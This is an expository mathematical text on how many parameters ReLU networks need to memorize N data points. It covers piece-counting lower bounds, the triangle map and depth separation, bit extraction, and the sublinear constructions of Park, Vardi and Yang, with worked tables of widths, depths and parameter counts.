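A first layer of W₁ ReLU units creates at most W₁ breakpoints, so the input to each second-layer unit has at most W₁ + 1 linear pieces. The second-layer ReLU can split each piece in two where it crosses zero. Adding W₂ such functions gives at most 2W₁W₂ + W₂ + 1 pieces. The network therefore cannot fit this dataset exactly if 2W₁W₂ + W₂ + 2 < N. For a million points and equal widths, each layer needs at least 707 units, and the construction uses 2,000.

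The bound applies to networks with one output and exactly two hidden layers, and a version with different constants covers any piecewise linear activation. It concerns the worst dataset, so easier data, such as images in general position, may need fewer units. But the worst dataset here has only two labels and evenly spaced points, so a fully connected network with two hidden layers needs order N parameters even when the set of labels is finite and the separation is as large as points on a line allow. Fitting such data with fewer parameters requires more than two hidden layers.

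### More layers

The construction extends to deeper, narrower networks. It divides the sorted points into consecutive blocks and fits each block with one pair of layers. For points outside its block, half of a pair's second-layer hard-tanh units return −1 and the other half return 1, so the pair adds zero to their predicted labels. In most pairs, one unit in each layer passes along the projected input and another passes along the running total.

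With 102 ReLU units per layer, each pair of layers fits 2,500 points. Fitting a million points takes 400 pairs, or 800 hidden layers, with 81,600 units and about 8.4 million parameters. This network is 20 times narrower than the one with two hidden layers, but has 20 times as many units and about twice as many parameters when d is small. If two neighbouring layers are wide enough to fit all the points, the remaining hidden layers can each have a single unit.

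Yun and colleagues conjectured that the number of points a network can always fit is proportional to its number of connections, whatever its depth. For arbitrary distinct inputs, the conjecture agrees with a lower bound of order N parameters that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997. Vardi and colleagues avoid that bound by requiring the inputs to be separated.

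## Repeated folding: alternating labels and binary digits

In all the networks so far, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of data points, whatever the labels are. Some patterns of labels need far fewer. A network with 20 hidden layers of two units each, with 121 parameters, can fit 1,048,576 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Each layer folds the line in half, and a single fold acts on every data point at once. Folding can also extract the binary digits of a number, which lets a network store many labels in one weight.

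### The triangle map

The fold is a small function that Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, called the mirror map. Later papers call it the triangle map:

φ(z) = σ(σ(2z) − σ(4z − 2)).

For z between 0 and 1/2, only the first inner unit is active, so φ(z) = 2z. For z between 1/2 and 1, both are active, so φ(z) = 2z − (4z − 2) = 2 − 2z. The graph is a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Outside the interval from 0 to 1, φ is zero.

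Applying φ to its own output gives two triangles. As z goes from 0 to 1/2, φ(z) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of φ(φ(z)) is a complete triangle. As z goes from 1/2 to 1, φ(z) falls back to 0, and the graph repeats the triangle. Each further application squeezes the previous graph into the left half of the interval and puts its mirror image in the right half, which doubles the number of pieces. After i applications, φ^(i) is a zigzag with 2^i straight pieces, whose slopes alternate between 2^i and −2^i.

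The outer ReLU in φ has no effect when z is between 0 and 1, so the next fold can use the difference of the two inner units directly. Each fold therefore takes one hidden layer of two units. A network with i folds has 6i + 1 parameters, so 20 folds give more than a million pieces with 121 parameters. Every fold uses the same weights, so a recurrent network, which applies one small network repeatedly, needs only seven parameters for any number of folds.

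### Counting pieces

Theorists count pieces because a piecewise linear function needs many of them to follow a curve closely, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains. One hidden layer of m units has at most m + 1 pieces on a line, so it would need 1,048,575 units to produce as many pieces as the 20 folds do.

The two-layer bound in the previous section extends to any depth. Suppose the layers so far divide the input line into p pieces on which every unit's output is linear. Each unit in the next layer adds at most one breakpoint per piece, so W units add at most Wp breakpoints, giving at most p + Wp = (W + 1)p pieces. The input line starts as one piece, so L layers of width W produce at most (W + 1)^L pieces.

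For two hidden layers, this bound is tighter than the earlier one, which included the first layer's breakpoints once for every second-layer unit. It raises the minimum width for a million evenly spaced points with alternating labels from 707 units per layer to 999.

Some networks reach the bound, such as one in *On Expressivity of Height in Neural Networks* (2023) with three units in every layer and 4^L pieces. To reach the maximum, the input to every unit must cross zero on every existing piece, and the weighted sums must keep all the old breakpoints. Each layer of the triangle map only doubles the number of pieces, although two units could in principle triple it.

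Telgarsky traces the advantage of depth to the difference between adding functions and composing them. The sum of two functions with 1,000 pieces each has at most 2,000 pieces, but applying one to the output of the other can give a million.

### Alternating labels

A suitable dataset turns this difference in pieces into a difference in network size. Let N = 2^k and place N points at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N − 1)/N. The point i/N has label 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd. The zigzag φ^(k) rises or falls by exactly 1 between neighbouring points, so its value at each point is the label. For eight points, three folds do this:

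| Point | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one fold | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| After two folds | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After three folds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first fold merges 1/8 with 7/8, 1/4 with 3/4, and 3/8 with 5/8. This does no harm because the points in each pair have the same label. The merged points are again evenly spaced with alternating labels. Each layer roughly halves the number of points left to fit, whereas an extra unit in a single wide layer adds only one breakpoint and so corrects only a few points.

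Telgarsky proved that shallow networks fit these labels badly unless they are extremely wide. In his theorem, an output of at least 1/2 counts as a prediction of 1. For N = 2^k points, a network with 2k layers of at most two units each makes no errors. The count is 2k because each fold keeps its outer ReLU as a separate layer, but k hidden layers are enough. Every ReLU network with L layers of at most W units each, where W ≤ 2^((k−3)/L − 1), gets at least one sixth of the points wrong.

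The second part follows from a bound on how often the network's prediction can change. A function with t pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so its predictions are constant on each of at most 2t intervals. At most 4t points lie in intervals that contain only one or two points. The other points, at least N − 4t of them, lie in intervals with three or more. Since the labels alternate and the prediction is constant on each interval, at least a third of these points are wrong, so the error rate is at least (N − 4t)/(3N). The condition on W ensures that t is at most N/8, which gives an error rate of at least 1/6.

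For 1,048,576 points, where k = 20, the piece bound and the theorem give these limits:

| Hidden layers | Width needed for an exact fit | Widths with at least a sixth of the points wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1,048,574 | up to 65,536 |
| 2 | at least 1,023 | up to 181 |
| 4 | at least 31 | up to 9 |
| 5 | at least 15 | up to 5 |
| 10 | at least 3 | 1 |

The zigzag is no steeper than it has to be. Neighbouring points are 1/N apart and their labels differ by 1, so any function that fits the data must have a slope of at least N somewhere.

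*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) calls it a major challenge to train networks with four or more layers and fewer than four units per layer on so few points. Its experiments instead use a smoothed version of the eight-point problem.

### One labelling out of 2^N

The exponential saving applies to one special labelling out of the 2^N possible two-way labellings of N points. Folding works on the alternating labelling because mirrored points have the same label at every stage. With random labels, about half of the mirrored pairs would have different labels, and the first fold would permanently merge the points in those pairs. This is why the merging network of Hernández and Zuazua needs up to two layers for each data point.

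Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the gap between deep and shallow networks from finite sets of points to whole functions. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units whose output differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. Telgarsky points out that this theorem also gives only one hard function for each k.

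The same paper considers a fixed architecture with P parameters and a fixed set of points, each randomly labeled 0 or 1. It proves that if there are enough points, then with high probability every setting of the weights gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. This sufficient number of points grows in proportion to P times the square of the depth, ignoring a logarithmic factor, whereas the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

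For example, a network with 25 folds and 151 parameters fits alternating labels on 33,554,432 points exactly. If the labels are random, the theorem implies that no setting of those 151 parameters is likely to get more than three quarters of them right, compared with about half for guessing.

According to *Neural Network Approximation*, it was still not known in 2020 which zigzags a deep network can produce, even when all the breakpoints lie at multiples of 1/2^n.

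### Reading binary digits

The label of the point i/N is the last binary digit of i, since even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1. Fewer folds give the earlier digits. The zigzag φ^(i) has 2^i pieces of equal width. If we number them from 0, the even-numbered pieces rise and the odd-numbered ones fall. The first i binary digits of a number z between 0 and 1 give the number of the piece that contains z, so that piece falls exactly when the i-th digit of z is 1.

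The number z = 5/8 is 0.101 in binary. After one fold, z is in piece 1 of 2 (counting from 0), which falls, so the first digit is 1. After two folds, z is in piece 2 of 4, which rises, so the second digit is 0. After three folds, z is in piece 5 of 8, which falls, so the third digit is 1.

To find out whether a piece rises or falls, a network can compute φ^(i) at two nearby points on the same piece and subtract. Vardi and colleagues do this for any whole number x with n binary digits, counting digits from the left:

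i-th bit of x = 2^(n+2−i) · σ( φ^(i)(x/2^n + 2^−(n+2)) − φ^(i)(x/2^n + 2^−(n+1)) ).

The two points are 2^−(n+2) apart and the slope is ±2^i, so the values at these points differ by 2^(i−n−2). The first value is larger only on a falling piece. The ReLU replaces the negative difference from a rising piece with 0, and the factor in front scales the positive difference from a falling piece to 1.

For x = 5 and n = 3, the two starting values are 5/8 + 1/32 = 0.65625 and 5/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. The calculation runs as follows:

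| Folds | First value | Second value | First minus second | Factor | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65625 | 0.6875 | | | |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The bits are 1, 0, 1, which is 5 in binary.

Following a single value and checking whether it is above 1/2 before each fold can give the wrong binary digits. For the second value, this test gives 1, 1, 1, because 0.6875, 0.625 and 0.75 are all above 1/2. When the first digit is 1, the fold computes 2 − 2z, which is 1 minus the remaining fraction, so every later 0 becomes a 1 and every later 1 becomes a 0. Using two values solves the problem because the fold that flips the digits also reverses the order of the two values.

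Each row of the table depends only on the row above it, so the network keeps the two current values and folds them once per digit. Vardi and colleagues build a network of width 5 that reads a run of consecutive digits with about three layers per digit. Four units fold the two values, and the fifth sums the digits read so far, weighted by place value, here 4·1 + 2·0 + 1. Reading 20 digits takes about 60 layers and 1,800 parameters. If the 20 digits are labels, one weight can hold the labels of many data points, which is the idea behind the network with about √N parameters.

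### The price of reading faster

A network with fewer layers has to read several digits at a time. To read r digits at once without folding, Bartlett and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and give each part a detector, a group of five units that outputs 1 if the number lies in that part and 0 if it lies in another.

For r = 2, there are four parts of width 1/4. The binary number 0.101, or 0.625 in decimal, lies in the third part, so the detectors output 0, 0, 1, 0. The first digit is 1 for numbers in the third and fourth parts, so it is the sum of those two detectors' outputs, which is 1. The second digit is the sum of the second and fourth outputs, which is 0. Multiplying 0.625 by 4 and subtracting 2·1 + 0 leaves 0.5, or 0.1 in binary, which contains the one remaining digit.

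A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so a detector needs a short ramp to go from 1 to 0. Numbers with a fixed number of digits leave gaps for these ramps, since the last such number in one part lies slightly below the first one in the next.

Each step reads r digits using five layers and 5·2^r + r + 1 units, which is 12 units for one digit and 5,131 for ten. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) gives a more compact version with two hidden layers of at most 2^(r+1) + 3 units. Both widths roughly double with each additional digit per step.

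Yang and Yang use a lemma that covers every depth. A network with L hidden layers and width 2^(⌈m/L⌉+2) + 2 can separate the first m digits of a number from the rest. The width is therefore about 2^(m/L), up to a constant factor. For 20 digits, the lemma gives:

| Hidden layers | Width | Parameters | Width that piece counting requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2,132 | at least 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 3,152 | at least 3 |
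| 5 | 66 | 17,954 | at least 15 |
| 4 | 130 | 51,612 | at least 31 |
| 2 | 4,098 | 16.8 million | at least 1,023 |

Halving the depth from 20 layers to 10 increases the number of parameters by about 50%, while halving it from four layers to two multiplies the number by more than 300.

The last column comes from the bound on pieces. Separating the first m digits from the rest means computing a staircase with 2^m steps, which has at least 2^m pieces. So (W + 1)^L must be at least 2^m, which means W must be at least 2^(m/L) − 1. The width in the lemma is at most about eight times 2^(m/L), so another construction could reduce it by at most a constant factor.

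Computing only the last binary digit is no easier, because the last digits of the integers from 0 to 2^m − 1 are the alternating labels. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a network with L layers and P parameters can compute these digits to within 1/2 only if m is at most of order L·log(P/L). Using ten times as many parameters at a fixed depth raises this limit by only about 3.3 digits per layer, while doubling the depth at a fixed width doubles it.

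## A network with about √N parameters, step by step

Bit extraction lets a network recover labels packed into the digits of one weight. The network also has to find the right digits for its input, and the number of parameters depends on how it does this. One method gives every input its own numbered slot, which marks the position of its label, and uses on the order of N^(2/3) parameters. Another method stores the inputs next to their labels and compares them with the incoming input one at a time, which reduces the number of parameters to about √N.

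### A table that holds only labels

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, gave the first construction with fewer than order N parameters. It needs order N^(2/3) parameters and only three units per layer.

They require the largest distance between two inputs to be less than Δ times the smallest. The parameter count depends on Δ only through its logarithm, which is small for digital images. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two different images are at least 1 apart, and two colour images of a × b pixels are at most 255√(3ab) apart. For ImageNet, log₂Δ is below 17.

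The network first projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands in its own unit interval (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on). This takes up to order N²√d·Δ intervals. A table with one label per interval would be far too large, so the next layers map the points into fewer intervals, halving the number each time.

If four points are in slots 1, 4, 9 and 14 out of 16, the layer leaves the two in slots 0 to 7 alone and moves the other two back by 8, to slots 1 and 6. Slot 1 now contains two points, which may have different labels. Shifting the two moved points one slot to the right, wrapping from slot 7 to slot 0 if necessary, puts them in slots 2 and 7 instead, so all four points are separate again.

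A shift fails only if it puts a right-hand point on top of a left-hand one, and each pair of one left-hand and one right-hand point rules out one shift. There are at most N²/4 pairs, because the product of the two group sizes is largest when each has N/2 points. So if the halved line has more than N²/4 slots, at least one shift works, and one layer of three units can apply it.

To read a table with V slots, the network divides it into √V stretches of √V slots each. One weight per stretch stores all of that stretch's labels in binary, one after another. The network selects the weight for the stretch containing the point, computes the point's position within it, and extracts the digits at that position. Selecting the weight takes order √V parameters, and so does extracting the digits. With N²/4 slots, the total is order N, so the parameter count does not improve.

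Park and colleagues therefore keep halving the number of slots by using more units. They cut the right half of the line into groups of a few points and give each group its own shift. Each halving takes about twice as many units as the one before, so getting down to V slots takes order N²/V units. The N²/V for squeezing and the √V for reading are equal when V = N^(4/3), and each is then N^(2/3).

For a million points, the final table has on the order of 100 million slots, and about 99 percent of them contain no data point. The packed weights store only the labels, not the inputs. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough for a million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, and 4.5 million for the 15.8 million labelled boxes in 600 classes in Open Images.

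### Storing the inputs beside the labels

Vardi and colleagues sort the projected points, cut the sorted list into blocks, and store each block's inputs and labels in weights. This removes the table and its empty slots, so storage grows with the number of points rather than the number of slots. Each point takes more digits, since the network has to store its position as well as its label.

The network is a chain of three subnetworks. The first projects the input, the second finds the block that contains it, and the third searches that block for the matching point and returns its label.

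### Stage 1: one number per input, with gaps of at least 2

The first subnetwork has a single hidden unit and computes

F₁(x) = (2N²√(πd)/δ) · σ(v·x + b).

As before, the bias b keeps the sum positive. The factor in front stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart.

A lemma from Park and colleagues shows that some direction v keeps the projected inputs a minimum distance apart. If v is a random unit vector, the probability that projecting onto it shrinks the distance between a given pair of inputs to less than √(8/(πd))/N² of its original length is below 2/N². There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that this happens to at least one pair is below (N − 1)/N. Since this is less than 1, some direction keeps every pair's projected distance at or above that fraction of the original.

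Vardi and colleagues then round each coordinate of v to about log₂(dN²√π) bits, so that v has a finite description. The rounding lowers the guaranteed gap to δ/(N²√(πd)), which the factor in F₁ scales to exactly 2.

If the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, the projected points lie between 0 and

R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ.

For a million points in 1,000 dimensions with r = 1 and δ = 0.1, R is about 5.6 × 10¹⁵, so a whole number in this range has up to 53 binary digits. Halving δ or quadrupling d adds one digit. The dimension otherwise affects only the first unit, which has d input weights and a bias.

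The network stores each point as its whole-number part. Gaps of at least 2 between points ensure that no two have the same whole-number part, and they leave room for the ramps that a ReLU network needs.

### Stage 2: two integers for each block

Suppose stage 1 has put four points at 3, 6, 9 and 14, with the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. We split them into two blocks of two and write each input with four binary digits. Joining the digits of a block gives one integer for its inputs and another for its labels:

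| Block | Points | Inputs in binary | Input integer | Labels | Label integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6 | 0011 0110 | 54 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 9, 14 | 1001 1110 | 158 | 1, 1 | 3 |

These four integers become weights of the network. When an input arrives, which we call the query, the second subnetwork has to produce the two integers of its block. It uses a detector for each block:

D(x) = σ(1 − σ(2a − 2x)) + σ(1 − σ(2x − 2b)) − 1.

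The number a is the integer part of the block's first point, and b is one more than the integer part of its last point. The first term is 1 for x ≥ a and falls to 0 at a − 1/2. The second term is 1 for x ≤ b and falls to 0 at b + 1/2. D(x) is therefore 1 from a to b and 0 beyond the two ramps. Because of the gaps of 2, no point from another block lies on a ramp.

Block 1 has a = 3 and b = 7, and block 2 has a = 9 and b = 15. For the query 6, the detectors give:

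- Block 1: σ(1 − σ(−6)) + σ(1 − σ(−2)) − 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- Block 2: σ(1 − σ(6)) + σ(1 − σ(−18)) − 1 = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

At each block in turn, the network adds D(x) times the input integer to one running total and D(x) times the label integer to another. For the query 6, the final totals are 1·54 + 0·158 = 54 and 1·2 + 0·3 = 2, the two integers of its own block.

This stage is another narrow stack, like the one that adds one breakpoint per layer. It produces m arbitrary values, one per block, using on the order of m parameters. Yang and Yang build it directly as a staircase-like function with at most two breakpoints between neighbouring blocks. This saves parameters because each value is a large integer that contains the inputs or the labels of a whole block.

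The points need not divide evenly into blocks. Yang and Yang fill the last block with copies of points from the start of the line, and no query from the last block can match these copies.

### Stage 3: reading, comparing and answering

The third subnetwork receives the query and the two integers, and goes through the block's stored points in order. Each input has ρ binary digits and each label has c. For each point, the subnetwork uses the folding method to extract the next ρ digits of the input integer, which give the stored input s, and the next c digits of the label integer, which give the stored label t.

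The network then compares s with the query x:

M(x, s) = σ(1 − σ(2s − 2x)) + σ(1 − σ(2x − 2s − 2)) − 1.

This is the block detector with a = s and b = s + 1, except that s is now a value the network has just read instead of a fixed weight. M is 1 if s is the whole-number part of the query. For every other stored point, the gap of 2 makes M equal to 0.

One more unit lets the label through if the comparison succeeds and blocks it otherwise:

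σ(2^(c+1)·M − 2^(c+1) + t).

When M = 1, the two large terms cancel and t remains. When M = 0, the sum is negative, because t is smaller than 2^(c+1), so the ReLU returns 0. The network adds these results up over the whole block. In the example, c = 1 and 2^(c+1) = 4, and the queries 6 and 14 give:

| Query | Input integer | Stored input s | Stored label t | M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
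| 6 | 54 | 3 | 1 | 0 | σ(0 − 4 + 1) = 0 |
| 6 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 1 | σ(4 − 4 + 0) = 0 |
| 14 | 158 | 9 | 1 | 0 | σ(0 − 4 + 1) = 0 |
| 14 | 158 | 14 | 1 | 1 | σ(4 − 4 + 1) = 1 |

The totals are 0 for the query 6 and 1 for the query 14, which are the correct labels. Without the comparison with 3, the network would have added the label of 3 and returned 1 for the query 6.

The subnetwork needs five units to read each of the two integers, one to carry the query and one to hold the running total, so its width is 12. This is the widest part of the network.

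The two readers run in parallel, so the network's depth depends on whichever has more digits to read. Labels with up to ρ digits therefore need no extra layers. With 53 digits per input, a network for 1,000 classes is exactly as deep as one for two. Real-valued labels between 0 and 1 work the same way if an error of 0.001 is acceptable, because dividing the interval into 1,000 steps gives 1,000 classes, whose labels have ten digits each.

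### Why the count grows like √N

The width is fixed, so the number of parameters is proportional to the number of layers. With m blocks of n points each, the second subnetwork has 3m + 2 layers, and the third has 3nρ + 2n + 2 if the labels have no more digits than the inputs. Both counts include an output layer, which is negligible at this scale.

The number of layers that find the block grows with the number of blocks, and the number that search it grows with the length of a block. Queries from every block pass through the same search layers, and only the two integers differ. All blocks therefore share the parameters of these layers, whereas the earlier networks used separate parameters for each point.

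Since n = N/m, the total is about

3m + (3ρ + 2)N/m.

The product of the two terms doesn't depend on m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at m ≈ √(ρN). Each block then has about √(N/ρ) points, and the total is about 6√(ρN) layers. If ρ grows like log N, as it does when δ shrinks like a power of N and d is fixed, the total has order √(N log N).

For a million points with 63 digits per input, different block sizes give these numbers of layers:

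| Blocks | Points per block | Layers that find the block | Layers that search it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 191,000,002 | 191,000,007 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,002 | 191,002 | 194,004 |
| 4,465 | 224 | 13,397 | 42,786 | 56,183 |
| 8,000 | 125 | 24,002 | 23,877 | 47,879 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 60,002 | 9,552 | 69,554 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 1,500,002 | 384 | 1,500,386 |

The network is far deeper than it needs to be if its blocks are very large or very small. With a single block, it would have to read the whole dataset for every query. It is little better than a network that handles the points one by one if each block has only two points.

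Vardi and colleagues use √(N log N) blocks with √(N/log N) points each, which is the third row. This is the best choice only when ρ is about log₂N, which is 20 for a million points. Yang and Yang instead adapt the block length to the number of digits per point. If T is the larger of ρ and the number of digits per label, their blocks have about √(N/T) points, and their network's depth has order √(NT), compared with T√(N/log N) for Vardi and colleagues' network. The two depths agree up to a constant when T grows like log N, but Yang and Yang's network is shallower when the points are so close together, or the labels so numerous, that T grows faster.

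The saving depends on the blocks getting longer as N grows. If each weight could hold only a fixed number of digits, the block length would be fixed too, and finding the right block would take order N layers. In the third row, each input integer has 14,112 binary digits.

The separation δ matters for a similar reason. The number of digits ρ grows like log(1/δ), so the network stays small even when δ is 1/N² or 1/N¹⁰. But if δ shrinks exponentially with N, then ρ has order N, and so does 6√(ρN).

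### How many points it takes to come out ahead

For the four points in the example, the recipe gives 8 + 30 = 38 layers, not counting the projection. A fully connected layer of width 12 has 156 parameters, so the network has almost 6,000, compared with 13 for a single hidden layer of four units. The deep network's parameter count grows more slowly with N, but its constant factor is much larger, so it uses fewer parameters only when the dataset is large.

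For N evenly spaced points on the interval from −1 to 1, d = 1, r = 1 and the separation is about 2/N, so R is about 8.9N³. With a million points, R is about 8.9 × 10¹⁸ and each input has 63 binary digits. With 100 million points, each input has 83.

With the block sizes of Vardi and colleagues, a million points take 4,465 blocks of 224 points. Finding the block takes 3·4,465 + 2 = 13,397 layers, and searching it takes 3·224·63 + 2·224 + 2 = 42,786. For 100 million points, the network has 51,552 blocks of 1,940 points, with 154,658 layers to find the block and 486,942 to search it. The wide layer has 2N parameters if we leave out the input weights, which can all be 1:

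| | 1 million points | 100 million points |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of width 12 | 56,183 | 641,600 |
| Parameters at 156 per layer | 8.8 million | 100 million |
| Wide layer, 2N | 2 million | 200 million |

The deep network is more than four times as large as the wide layer at a million points, the same size at about 23 million, and half as large at 100 million. Going from a million to 100 million points multiplies the size of the wide layer by 100 and that of the deep network by about 11.

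These figures depend on choices that Vardi and colleagues made for simplicity. Three changes show how much:

- **Shorter blocks.** The best block length for a million points, 125 instead of 224, lowers the count from 8.8 million to 7.5 million.
- **A better projection.** Points that already lie on a line don't need a stage 1 that works for every possible arrangement. Stretching the line until the gaps are 2 gives 21 digits per input instead of 63 for a million points, and 28 instead of 83 for 100 million. The counts fall to 4.4 million and 50 million, and the deep network overtakes the wide layer at a little over five million points.
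- **A different reader.** With the explicit constants in Yang and Yang's theorem, a million evenly spaced points need 24,553 hidden layers of width 22. The network is less than half as deep but has more parameters, 12.4 million, because each layer has 506.

Counting only non-zero weights, as Vardi and colleagues do, has a larger effect than any of these. Most units in the network copy one value or combine two or three, so a layer of width 12 has 156 possible parameters, of which only about a dozen are non-zero. By this rough count, the network has about 0.7 million non-zero parameters for a million points and about 8 million for 100 million points. It is smaller than the wide layer from about 100,000 points onwards.

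A narrower fully connected network could come close to these figures. Vardi and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that width 3 is enough for their construction, as it is for Park and colleagues' construction. A fully connected layer of width 3 has only 12 parameters, though doing the same calculation with three units per layer would probably take more layers.

The older construction probably also needs fewer parameters at realistic dataset sizes. Park and colleagues give 0.7 million parameters for ImageNet. Scaled up in proportion to N^(2/3), that becomes about 15 million for 100 million points, compared with 100 million for the fully connected network of width 12. On that extrapolation, the √N network becomes smaller only at tens of trillions of points. This comparison is rough because one network classifies images into 1,000 classes and the other classifies points on a line into two,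 and because Park and colleagues' networks need a constant factor more parameters to use ReLUs. But the parameters are counted the same way for both, including zero weights wherever two layers are fully connected.

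## Choosing any width and depth in between

The network with about √N parameters is only 12 units wide, and even with the best choice of blocks it has 47,879 layers for a million points. A wider network can use fewer layers but needs more parameters, about N/L at depth L, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues reached this count by running many narrow networks side by side, but they left out zero weights. Yang and Yang later reached the same count in fully connected networks.

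### Narrow networks side by side

Vardi and colleagues project the inputs onto a line, as before, and cut the sorted points into subsets of L² consecutive points. For each subset they build a separate network of constant width, which finds the query's block and then searches it. The networks run in parallel on the same query, and the output layer adds their results.

If the N points are divided into subsets of L² points, a network for each subset needs about √(L²) = L layers. The N/L² networks together have a width of about N/L² and about (N/L²)·L = N/L parameters. L can be anything from 1 to √N, and at L = √N there is only one subset.

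The sum is the right label only if every network outputs 0 for points outside its own subset. The networks already do this without extra parts. A query from another subset triggers none of a network's block detectors, so the totals for both integers stay at 0. The search stage then receives only zeros, and a label of 0 adds nothing to the output.

A million points with 63 binary digits per input can be split into 100 subsets of 10,000, with a narrow network for each. With blocks of 13 points, each subset has 770 blocks, and the earlier formulas give 2,312 layers to find the block and 2,485 to search it. The total depth is 4,797, a tenth of the depth before the split, while the width rises from 12 to 1,200. Each narrow network has about a dozen non-zero parameters per layer, so the total rises from about 0.6 million to 5.8 million, a tenfold increase for a tenfold cut in depth, as the N/L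 rule predicts.

The parameter count is much larger if it includes zero weights. A fully connected layer of 1,200 units has 1.44 million parameters, nearly all of them zero here because the narrow networks don't exchange values. The 4,797 layers together have 6.9 billion. In general, a fully connected network of width N/L² and depth L has about N²/L³ parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is less than N only if L is greater than the cube root of N, which is 100 for a million points.

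### One reader for all the blocks

For any given data point, 99 of the 100 narrow networks return 0, yet each has its own layers for reading digits. Yang and Yang use one set of digit-reading layers for all blocks, however wide the network is. Like Daubechies and colleagues, they also use the connections between wide layers, so a wide network can find the right block among many in few layers. This reduces the width from about N/L² to about √N/L. For a million points at a depth of 10, the width falls from 10,000 units to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

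The network has the same three stages as the narrow one: project, find the block, search the block. Three whole numbers set its shape:

- S is the block size, the number of points whose inputs and labels share one pair of stored integers.
- γ is the group size, the number of stored points that the search stage reads and compares at the same time.
- T is the extraction depth, the number of layers that the search stage spends on reading the digits of one group.

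The search stage works through a block in G = ⌈S/γ⌉ groups. Each group takes T layers to read, two layers to compare with the query and one layer to let the matching label through. The search therefore takes G(T + 3) layers. Yang and Yang allow twice as many for finding the block and one for the projection, so the depth is

L = 3G(T + 3) + 1.

The network reads a group of points in parallel by using subtraction. In the four-point example, the second block contained the points 9 and 14 with four binary digits each, stored as 1001 1110, or 158. With γ = 2, one reader extracts the first four digits, which give 9, and a second reader extracts all eight, which give 158. The second point is then 158 − 16·9 = 14, because shifting 9 by four binary places multiplies it by 16. The label integer of this block is 3, or 11 in binary, and the same method gives the labels 1 and 3 − 2·1 = 1. The network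 compares the query with 9 and 14 at once and adds up the labels of the points that match.

The second reader must extract twice as many digits as the first in the same T layers, and the width of a reader that extracts m digits grows like 2^(m/T). If T equals ρ, the number of digits in one input, the first reader extracts one digit per layer, the second extracts two, and the last of γ readers extracts γ. Each additional point in the group roughly doubles the width, while the depth of the search falls only in proportion to γ.

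The explicit formulas in Yang and Yang's proof show what this requires. The figures below are for evenly spaced points on a line with two labels, treated as if their spacing were unknown. T is 63 for a million points and 123 for a trillion. For each γ, the blocks are as short as possible without making the second stage wider than the third.

| γ | Width | Layers, a million points | Parameters | Layers, a trillion points | Parameters |
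|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 24,553 | 12.4 million | 33,675,265 | 17 billion |
| 2 | 50 | 5,941 | 15.1 million | 7,937,623 | 20 billion |
| 3 | 94 | 2,179 | 19.4 million | 2,777,545 | 25 billion |
| 4 | 170 | 991 | 28.8 million | 1,295,407 | 38 billion |

For a million points, increasing γ from 1 to 4 cuts the depth by a factor of 25. The reduction is much more than fourfold because the wider network can also distinguish more blocks in each layer, which shrinks the blocks from 124 points to 20 and shortens the search. The parameter count more than doubles.

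At a million points, all four networks have more parameters than the single wide layer, which has 2N. At a trillion points, they are more than 50 times smaller than that layer. With γ = 8, fitting a trillion points takes 67,285 layers of width 2,138, for a total of 308 billion parameters.

Lowering T also exchanges depth for width. If T is 21 instead of 63, a single reader extracts three digits per layer. With γ = 1, the formulas then give a network with 4,969 layers of width 46 and 10.7 million parameters for a million points. This network has slightly fewer parameters than any in the table, and is shallower and narrower than the one with γ = 2. Reading several points at once is less efficient because the reader for the second point extracts the first point's digits again.

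### Width times depth

The rule connecting width and depth follows from the sizes of the second and third stages. The second stage must find the right one of N/S blocks, so W²L has to be at least of order N/S. The third stage reads S points in groups of γ with about T layers per group, so L is of order ST/γ. Multiplying N/S by this depth gives

W²L² ≈ (N/S)·(ST/γ) = NT/γ.

The block size S cancels out of the product W·L, so changing S only trades width against depth. Longer blocks give deeper, narrower networks.

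T has to be about as large as the number of digits per input or label, whichever is greater. For a fixed dimension d, this is at most of order log(1/δ) + log C. The group size γ can be about log W, since γ readers need a width of about 2^γ. Substituting both gives Yang and Yang's upper bound:

W²L² log W ≲ N(log(1/δ) + log C).

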